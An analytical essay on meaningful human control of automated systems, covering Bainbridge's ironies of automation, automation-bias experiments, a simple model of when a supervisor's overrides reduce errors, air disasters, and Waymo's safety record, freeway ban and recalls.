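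This list is useful to an engineer who wants to know who could influence a system and how. It doesn't answer the objection, though, because society influences nearly every product on sale. An answer would need to set a minimum level of influence below which control is not meaningful. Calvert describes earlier work that scores how far each person connected with an automated car can exert meaningful control over it. But those scores would still need such a minimum, and he acknowledges that research on measuring control is still under way.

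Calvert's focus on what happens after an incident is more helpful. If the survey vehicle tears a net, a manufacturer that can find out and change the software before the next dive has more control than one that sells the vehicle and never hears of it again. Under the system reading, an inspector could check whether the manufacturer can do both. However, such control comes too late to save the net that was already torn.

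### Who understands a learned system?

Tracing requires someone who understands the system, which is hard to achieve when the system learned its behaviour from data. The engineers who trained it often can't explain why it made a particular decision. If tracing required such explanations, very few learned systems would meet the tracing condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the person be in a position to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, even if she doesn't know how it reaches each decision. They mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't predict the result, but she knows she has chosen a random method, and she can't blame the coin.

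The comparison is limited because everyone knows the odds of a coin toss. Suppose the survey vehicle finds 990 of 1,000 nets in tests over sand. Its engineers can then estimate that it misses about 1% of nets on sand. A further 10,000 tests over sand would make that estimate more precise, but the engineers would still have learned nothing about how it performs over rock. The program that looked for snow had the same kind of flaw, and good results on ordinary pictures hid it.

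The engineers could also test the vehicle over rock, or the company could keep it away from rock. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that if an automated car can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, people may still be able to keep it under meaningful control by giving it a separate lane. A narrow operating domain therefore helps with control as well as safety, since it leaves fewer situations that somebody has to understand.

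They doubted that military commanders of their day met either demand of tracing, and cited a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, the chance that the enemy could tamper with its software, and the training of the people who monitor it. A civilian company has a similar problem when knowledge of its product is spread across hundreds of employees. Tracing requires at least one person who knows enough about the whole system and knows that she will have to answer for it.

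### Can automation and control both be high?

Albrecht and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that some systems are valuable because no competent person takes part in their decisions. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects a related assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate scales and argues that designers should often aim high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. An airbag is highly automated but gives the person in the car almost no control, because there is no time for them to act.

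Albrecht and colleagues could accept most of this. They think meaningful human control works well when software supports a person who was in charge from the start, and the photographer is such a person. She sees the picture on the screen and can take another, whereas the scientist on the survey ship sees nothing until the vehicle comes back.

The scientist may have a great deal of control in the sense of getting the result she asked for, perhaps more than with an unsteady human pilot. But for six hours she has no say in the machine's decisions, and a better screen won't change that. Shneiderman's point therefore counts against the idea of a general trade-off between automation and control, but it doesn't show how anyone could take part in the decisions of a machine they can't reach in time.

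### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would drop the word "control", at least for the armed forces. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene, which is close to the operator reading. Like Albrecht and colleagues, they think such control conflicts with autonomy, and they find it paradoxical to deploy an autonomous machine and then limit its abilities so that a human can control it.

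They propose "meaningful human command" instead. The idea comes from mission command, a military practice in which a commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. On this view, the person who matters most is the human in command, whom Albrecht and colleagues exclude.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional battle. A soldier needs urgent surgery and aircraft can't reach him, so the commander sends him to hospital in a driverless ground vehicle. From the three routes the vehicle offers, the commander picks one that is partly under tree cover, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't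 get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, because the vehicle served the commander's purpose of saving the soldier while staying hidden and avoiding delay. But the approval arrived after the vehicle had acted. If the commander had known about an ambush on the detour, a refusal might have come too late. The vehicle had to work out which of its instructions mattered most, which a human subordinate would do using training and experience shared with the commander. They accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't carry over to machines, and they describe setting suitable limits for a machine as both a technical and a governance challenge.

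The scientist can avoid much of this problem by telling her vehicle to surface whenever it would otherwise have to break one of her rules. The usual result is an unfinished map. The vehicle carrying the soldier has no comparable safe option, since he may die if it stops. Command from a distance works best when the machine can abandon its task without serious harm.

Meaningful human command is close to the system reading, because the machine follows a person's reasons while that person is absent. It is usefully narrower because it names a particular person, the commander, whereas under the system reading a company could point to its designers, its customers or the regulator.

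### What survives of the argument

If meaningful human control requires a competent person to take part in a system's individual decisions, Albrecht and colleagues are right that it is incompatible with systems whose value depends on leaving that person out. The survey vehicle can't be under such control while it is out of contact. On the system reading, however, it could still be under meaningful human control, depending on what it responds to and who understands it.

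Albrecht and colleagues support the operator reading by arguing that only a person close to the decisions can fairly answer for them. The drunk driver is a counterexample to this general principle, since the choice that makes him responsible for a crash came hours before it. His case may not carry over to a scientist who did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen how her vehicle behaved.

The phrase "meaningful human control" fits either reading because it doesn't specify which humans should control what. For the survey vehicle, the engineers control which sonar images it learns from, the scientist controls where it goes, and an official may control whether it can dive there. Nobody controls the turn around the net while it is happening. The fisherman who owns the net controls none of these things, although a notice with the date and place of the dive would at least let him move the net.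 If a law required "meaningful human control" without specifying further, the company could point to whichever of these kinds of control it already had.

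## Does a supervising human make an automated system safer?

The operator reading of meaningful human control calls for a competent person close to a machine's decisions, mainly so that somebody can answer for them. Many people also expect her to make the machine safer, because she can catch its mistakes. But she may also miss mistakes or replace a good decision with a bad one, so her net effect on safety depends on how often she does each.

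### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why a better machine can make its supervisor's job harder. She was thinking mostly of industrial plants where a computer runs the process while an operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong.

Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to automate them away. But designers also make mistakes, and these can become a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The operator still has to do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate and monitor everything else, without the easy tasks that used to keep her in practice.

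Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching a computer do the work, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet she takes over only when something is wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual.

The operator also needs to understand the plant well enough to deal with a fault she hasn't met before. Bainbridge thought that people gain this understanding by running a process and seeing the results, and lose it if they seldom use it. She mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on skills that their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later operators would not have.

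Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer within seconds doesn't have that time.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, then asks a person to monitor those decisions. The operator can't follow the calculations as they happen, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to run the process, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to check the results. The computer may also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly and the computer runs the pump harder, the readings stay normal until the pump reaches its limit.

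Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators, although simulators can't prepare them for faults that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she argued that the response must be automatic and reliable, without relying on the operator. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant shouldn't be built. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would let the machine shut itself down, much as a driverless car enters a minimal risk condition.

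Her five-page paper draws on other people's studies and on cases she knew, not on an experiment of her own. In one case, managers had to be present on a plant's night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Many of her claims can still be tested.

### Watching and taking over

Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. She cited work by Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour, but their performance didn't collapse, so "impossible" seems too strong. However, Mackworth's pointer made several double steps every half-hour, while the supervisor of a very reliable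 machine may wait months for something to happen. The supervisor's attention may well wander further, as a safety driver's did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

An alarm can watch in her place. Then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

A supervisor who is paying attention still has to take over in time. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel while the car kept to 50 km/h on a rural road and overtook slower traffic. Once in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him, and would hit him unless the driver intervened.

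George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing steering between a driver and automation. Under *shared control*, both steer at the same time, so the driver feels what the automation is doing and corrects it continuously. Under *traded control*, the automation steers alone until the driver turns the wheel hard enough to take over completely.

Drivers reacted much later under traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and came closer to a collision. This fits Bainbridge's view that a person who is already helping to control a process is better placed to rescue it than one who only watches.

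George and colleagues expected drivers to feel more in control on runs where they reacted quickly, but found the opposite. Drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster under shared steering, which counts against complacency as the explanation. Perhaps drivers who react early make such a small correction that it doesn't feel like much. A supervisor who feels in control may still be slow to prevent a crash.

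The study was small, and its drivers, aged 23 to 36, came mostly from the university. George and colleagues also detected the driver's response in different ways under the two arrangements, which may account for part of the gap. The experiment is a weak test of vigilance because each run lasted under two minutes and the drivers knew that the car might fail, so it can't show how they would react after 200 uneventful hours.

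### Accepting wrong advice

Some supervisors approve an error even when they are looking directly at it. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to one's own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a clean measure of this bias, the number of cases in which someone first reaches the right answer and then abandons it after seeing a wrong one from the machine.

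Wrong suggestions from an automated system can make the person checking it much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

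Other experiments find much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI decision aid at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at the West Point military academy at 3.9%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks from their own field.

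That is not reassuring, because Dratsch's radiologists were also experts on a task from their own field. Effort may explain some of the variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested data labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. A supervisor who can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to object has a reason to stop checking and can easily do so.

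### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

A machine's advice can make a person better at her job even if following it sometimes leads her to make mistakes. But if the system could run without her, the relevant comparison is between the person and machine together and the machine alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result bears directly on the usual form of human oversight.

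The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, a program spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and the two together reached 69%. People who classified pictures of birds, in an experiment with the same design and an equally accurate program, scored 81% alone and 90% with the program's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the machine.

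Pairs also did relatively better when they created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose between fixed options. Neither explanations of the AI's reasoning nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference, though both are popular remedies for poor oversight.

The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but later trials in medicine used large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can discuss a case in ordinary words. Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases and gave some of them access to OpenAI's GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits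 and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

The physicians may not have known how to use the tool, so Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that gives its own diagnosis, compares it with the clinician's, and lists where they agree and disagree. They tested it with 70 clinicians. Those with ordinary resources scored 75%, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first finished with 82%. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract. Neither AI-assisted group differed significantly from the AI alone, but the AI-alone score came from only 30 responses, so the trial can't settle whether the clinicians added anything.

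Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that when the clinician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis followed her answer. If the AI copies her answer, it will not catch many of her errors.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recent meta-analyses. Clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the gain varies widely and the risk of bias is substantial. There may be exceptions where the pair does better than either the clinician or the program alone. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, senior clinicians identified a missing part of the brain in unborn babies with 96.8% accuracy, a program averaged 97%, and a combined score reached 98.1%. The gain is small, and a fixed formula combined the two judgements,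 so nobody had to decide when to overrule the program.

Written cases are a hard test for a clinician working with a model, because she can't examine the patient and has only the information given to the model. She might add more at the bedside.

### The arithmetic of an override

A simple model shows how good a supervisor has to be. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A supervisor catches and corrects a share *d* of those errors. She also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the decisions that were correct. Without her, the error rate is *e*. With her, it is

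e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first part is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds. If all errors do equal harm, she makes the system safer only if

f < e·d / (1 − e).

If a supervisor catches half of a machine's errors and the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, she must wrongly override fewer than about 1 in 2,000 correct decisions to reduce total errors. If the machine is wrong once in 100,000, the limit is about 1 in 200,000. The table shows what happens when a supervisor keeps wrongly overriding 1 in 2,000 correct decisions as the machine improves.

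| Per million decisions | Machine wrong 1 in 1,000 | Machine wrong 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a supervisor | 1,000 | 10 |
| Errors she catches | 500 | 5 |
| Errors she adds | about 500 | about 500 |
| Errors with a supervisor | about 1,000 | about 505 |

The human supervisor is equally careful in both columns, but she makes no difference with the weaker machine and multiplies the errors by 50 with the better one.

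The same model applies to the fake hotel reviews, where the program was wrong 27% of the time. If people corrected half of its errors (an assumed figure), spoiling more than about 18% of its correct answers would bring accuracy below the program's own 73%. Their final accuracy was 69%, so under this assumption they must have spoiled about 24%.

In practice, errors rarely do equal harm. If a supervisor wrongly stops a taxi, the passenger usually loses a minute, whereas a missed error may kill somebody. If a missed error does *H* times as much harm as a wrong override, the limit on *f* is *H* times higher. With *H* = 100, the supervisor of the better machine can make one mistaken override in 2,000 and still prevent as much harm as she causes. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that a human may be worth including in X-ray and bail decisions, even if she lowers average accuracy, if she prevents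 rare but very harmful errors.

The model also treats *d* as fixed. If Bainbridge is right, *d* falls as the machine improves, because the supervisor gets less practice and pays less attention. *d* also depends on which errors the machine makes, since a supervisor adds little protection if whatever misleads the machine also misleads her. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested a language model and two groups of physicians on 40 rare diseases. The language model failed on four cases, and most of the physicians in both groups failed on the same four before they had any help from it. For those cases *d* was close to zero, even though the physicians were right about many of the others.

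New kinds of failure strengthen the case for a supervisor. A company estimates the error rate *e* from conditions it has already seen. Suppose a car errs once in 100,000 decisions in ordinary traffic, but then a flood covers the road markings and it gets half its decisions wrong. If the supervisor still catches half the errors, she now helps as long as she spoils fewer than half of the correct decisions, which almost any adult could manage. She might still do more harm than good over the whole year, so her value depends heavily on whether she can recognise the flood as a reason to intervene and otherwise leave the car alone. She may also be able to halt every car in the city at once, which a model of single decisions doesn't capture.

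### Two kinds of air disaster

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller working alone in Zurich noticed late and told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance systems on board gave instructions for the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller while the cargo crew followed the automatic system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

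If both crews had obeyed the automatic advice, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. The two on-board systems had coordinated their instructions, but the controller didn't know what they had advised. In the model's terms, his instruction turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The crew had reason to trust him, though, because the rules at the time didn't make clear enough which instruction took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it.

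The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the opposite danger. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with software that could push its nose down by moving part of the tail. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots repeatedly pulled the nose up, and the software pushed it back down, until the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

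The Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines pilots had good reason to override the software, but the design made it very hard. The Lion Air crew didn't know the software existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manual. The Ethiopian crew did know and cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. A person can still prevent a crash in such a case. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely.

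People who want to remove operators cite the Überlingen collision, and people who want to keep them cite the 737 MAX crashes. Neither example provides the rates used in the model, because estimating them requires counting the interventions that went well too.

### Waymo's safety drivers

In 2019, Waymo came close to comparing the same driving with and without a supervising human. During most of the 6.1 million miles in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, a safety driver supervised the self-driving car from behind the wheel and could take over. Whenever the driver did, Waymo used a simulation to estimate what the car would have done without the intervention.

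Engineers first feed the car's recorded sensor data into the same version of its software and let it drive on in simulation. If the simulated car overlaps with another road user's actual path, they then model how that person would have reacted, for instance by braking. The event counts as a contact only if the two still touch.

By this method, safety drivers prevented 27 contacts and made two others less severe, while 20 contacts happened anyway. On four occasions the car was slowing for a right turn when another driver tried to pass it on the right, and the safety driver took over before the car turned into the other vehicle. The eight most serious events set off an airbag or would have, and five of them occurred only in the simulation. So the safety drivers seem to have prevented more than half of the contacts, including most of the worst.

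These figures depend on Waymo's own models, which give each road user a single predictable response. In one simulated crash, a driver was going the wrong way at night, and the engineers assumed that he would not have swerved or braked. Real people might have avoided some of the simulated contacts and had others that the models did not predict. The results also describe the software of 2019.

According to the simulation, only 27 takeovers prevented contact. These were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers. Most had nothing to do with safety, and others were precautionary. If each had carried even a small risk of a crash, the safety drivers might have done more harm than good. Evidently most takeovers were harmless, as expected when *H* is high.

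Even so, useful interventions were rare. Twenty-seven contacts in 6.1 million miles is about one every 226,000 miles, so a safety driver who covered 30,000 miles a year would have prevented one about every seven and a half years.

### When a supervisor helps

Waymo's safety drivers saw the road through the windscreen, which gave them information that didn't come from the car. Many supervisors lack this advantage. Someone who watches from an office through the car's cameras has much less independent information, and a doctor who reads the same typed case as the model has almost none.

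The errors were also easy to see. Any driver can tell something is wrong when a car starts to turn across another car's path. But the survey submarine that can't recognise nets on rock looks competent over sand, so a scientist could watch it there all day without learning of the problem.

The supervising driver also had time to act, because another car usually takes a few seconds to become a danger. That is enough for someone who is already watching with her hands near the wheel, but not for someone who first has to put down a book. A pilot who passes out in an F-16 has even less time, and nobody else could judge what to do before the plane hit the ground.

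The safety drivers also got practice at taking over. They did so more than 27,000 times, at least once every 226 miles on average, though usually for a trivial reason. As the car improves, its supervisor will get less of this practice, and her employer will have to pay for simulators instead.

If a supervisor lacks one of these advantages, it often makes more sense to change her job than to tell her to concentrate harder. The officer ashore who has no time to judge a ferry's course changes could have only the power to stop it. Her mistakes would then do little damage, provided the ferry could stop safely. If her information comes only from the ferry's sensors, the company could give her a separate radar picture. Neither change would help much against an error that looks normal in all the data she could check. Engineers have to find such errors by testing before the ferry sails.

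A safety driver who makes an early test car safer can make a later one less safe. To know when to remove the driver, a company must also apply Waymo's simulation to every case in which a driver took over and something went wrong, to estimate what the car would have done without the intervention.

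## What happened when the driver was taken out of the car?

Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way, according to Waymo. On city streets they have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But they have driven into closed freeway lanes, and in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways. In December 2025, a power cut left many of them stuck in San Francisco, waiting for people in an office to answer their requests.

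### How the cars compare with human drivers

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. In a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crashes in 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has to report even very minor crashes to NHTSA. For human drivers, the researchers divided the number of vehicles in police crash records by the miles people drove.

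They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, which left out freeways. They also weighted the human crash rate by where Waymo drives. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or five crashes per million miles, even if most human driving is in the suburbs.

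Waymo's figures count each Waymo car that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the police record one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Using the number of human crashes instead would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad by comparison.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raised the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. They did not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

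Kusano and colleagues found the largest gain at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 87% to 99%.

Using the same method, Waymo later reported 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, over 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026. The confidence interval for that reduction is roughly 82% to 99%. The reduction corresponds to three crashes instead of about 50. The table gives results through June 2026.

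| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which are standard for rare events, and they treat the human rate as exactly known. They cover only random variation, so they would not reveal an error in the human benchmark.

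The gap between three serious-injury crashes and the 58 expected of human drivers is very unlikely to be due to chance. From April to June 2026, the cars drove about another 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about eight serious-injury crashes over that distance, but Waymo's count didn't rise. The count may still rise, because Waymo relies on the police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

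### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo chose the method, did the analysis and has a great deal to gain from the result, but it publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Without the correction for unreported injuries, for instance, the reduction in injury crashes would be only somewhat smaller, about 74% instead of 82%.

San Francisco has a large effect on the overall figures. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because the human rate there is high (6.71 per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix). Waymo's own rate is similar in both cities. In Los Angeles the reduction in injury crashes is 65%, well below the average. This is still a large improvement, but a city about to admit driverless cars shouldn't assume it will get the 82% reduction.

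The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. It is a reasonable benchmark for testing whether Waymo's cars improve on current traffic, but it can't show whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested the effect of old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than people driving models from 2018 to 2021. New safety features therefore seem to explain very little of the gap.

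An empty driver's seat also means one fewer person who could be hurt. But airbags open whether or not anyone is sitting there, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

Other gaps are harder to close. The cities have no appreciable snow, so the results can't show how the cars would cope with a Minnesota winter. The mileage data are annual averages and don't account for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. The comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when one stops suddenly and two other drivers collide while avoiding it. Police records have the same gap for human drivers, but it is unclear whether human drivers cause such crashes as often.

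Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistical test of them. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles (an assumed round number, close to the American average), they would have about 2.7 fatal crashes in 271 million miles. An average driver would have a 7% chance of covering that distance without one.

Researchers outside the company also broadly find fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, a smaller reduction than in Waymo's headline numbers, but their figure covers a broader class of crashes, many of them minor. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year, as the company put more of them on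 the road. Residents may reasonably care about that total too, though it doesn't measure how well the cars drive.

On surface streets in these cities, then, removing the driver seems to have made driving considerably safer. The freeway record is different.

### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed the following summer, describes the cars' trouble with roadworks. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo drove past signs for a closed ramp into planned roadworks on a Phoenix freeway. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had measures in place to improve the cars' response to closures.

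On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to the filing, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

That month, Elliot Slade was riding with his fiancée when their car entered a construction zone and police chased it. He told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that he had seen the signs and lights and that the car sped up. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

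Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles by sending them new software. The update was meant to make the cars recognise roadworks more reliably, give them more priority and slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and passengers' freeway trips returned gradually from late July, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

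The remedy didn't work well enough. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, holding back the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* attributes these dates to a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars.

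On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. It also noted that the November incidents had happened after Waymo's corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction.

Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant but weak evidence of safety. A road worker behind a row of cones has very little protection from a car travelling at freeway speed, and a few entries without a collision may just have been lucky. Waymo's crash statistics don't show whether the workers are safe either, because they cover only surface streets and count only crashes. Having 95% fewer serious-injury crashes in the city is compatible with posing an unacceptable risk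 to workers on the freeway.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will review the evidence and decide. Waymo has meanwhile stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets as well, but it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

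On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filings on a car-news site, lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. California's ban was still in force at the end of November.

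The DMV exercised a good deal of human control here without driving the cars. It approves the operating domain, and had last done so on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). Less than a year later, it removed freeways from that domain by order. But both the DMV and Waymo's committee could act only after cars had entered the roadworks.

### Other incidents and recalls

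The other recall of 19 November followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled to it. Then passing traffic blocked its view of him, the intersection looked clear, and it rolled forward into another vehicle. A human driver would normally remember being told to wait. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

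Waymo's cars had a similar fault around school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

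In the flood recall, too, the car detected the danger but didn't respond strongly enough. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and kept going, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as a tendency to slow without stopping on faster roads. In May the company paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

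In the most serious open case, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating.

People will disagree about whether this list proves the cars are dangerous, since human drivers do all these things every day. Unlike human drivers, the cars can be recalled, and an update can correct a mistake in thousands of them within weeks. But because the cars share software, they can also share mistakes. Seven Waymos made the same kind of error on one day in May, and a faulty update would go to every car.

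### The people who remain

A driverless taxi service still needs staff. The remote assistants, who answer help requests from the cars, are the closest to the driving.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street. The car stops and sends a request. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the van's driver has gone indoors, and answers that the van is parked. The car can then plan a way around it. The software can also reject an assistant's suggestion. Waymo says that its assistants supply information while the software drives, and that an outside auditor found the programme consistent with industry practice.

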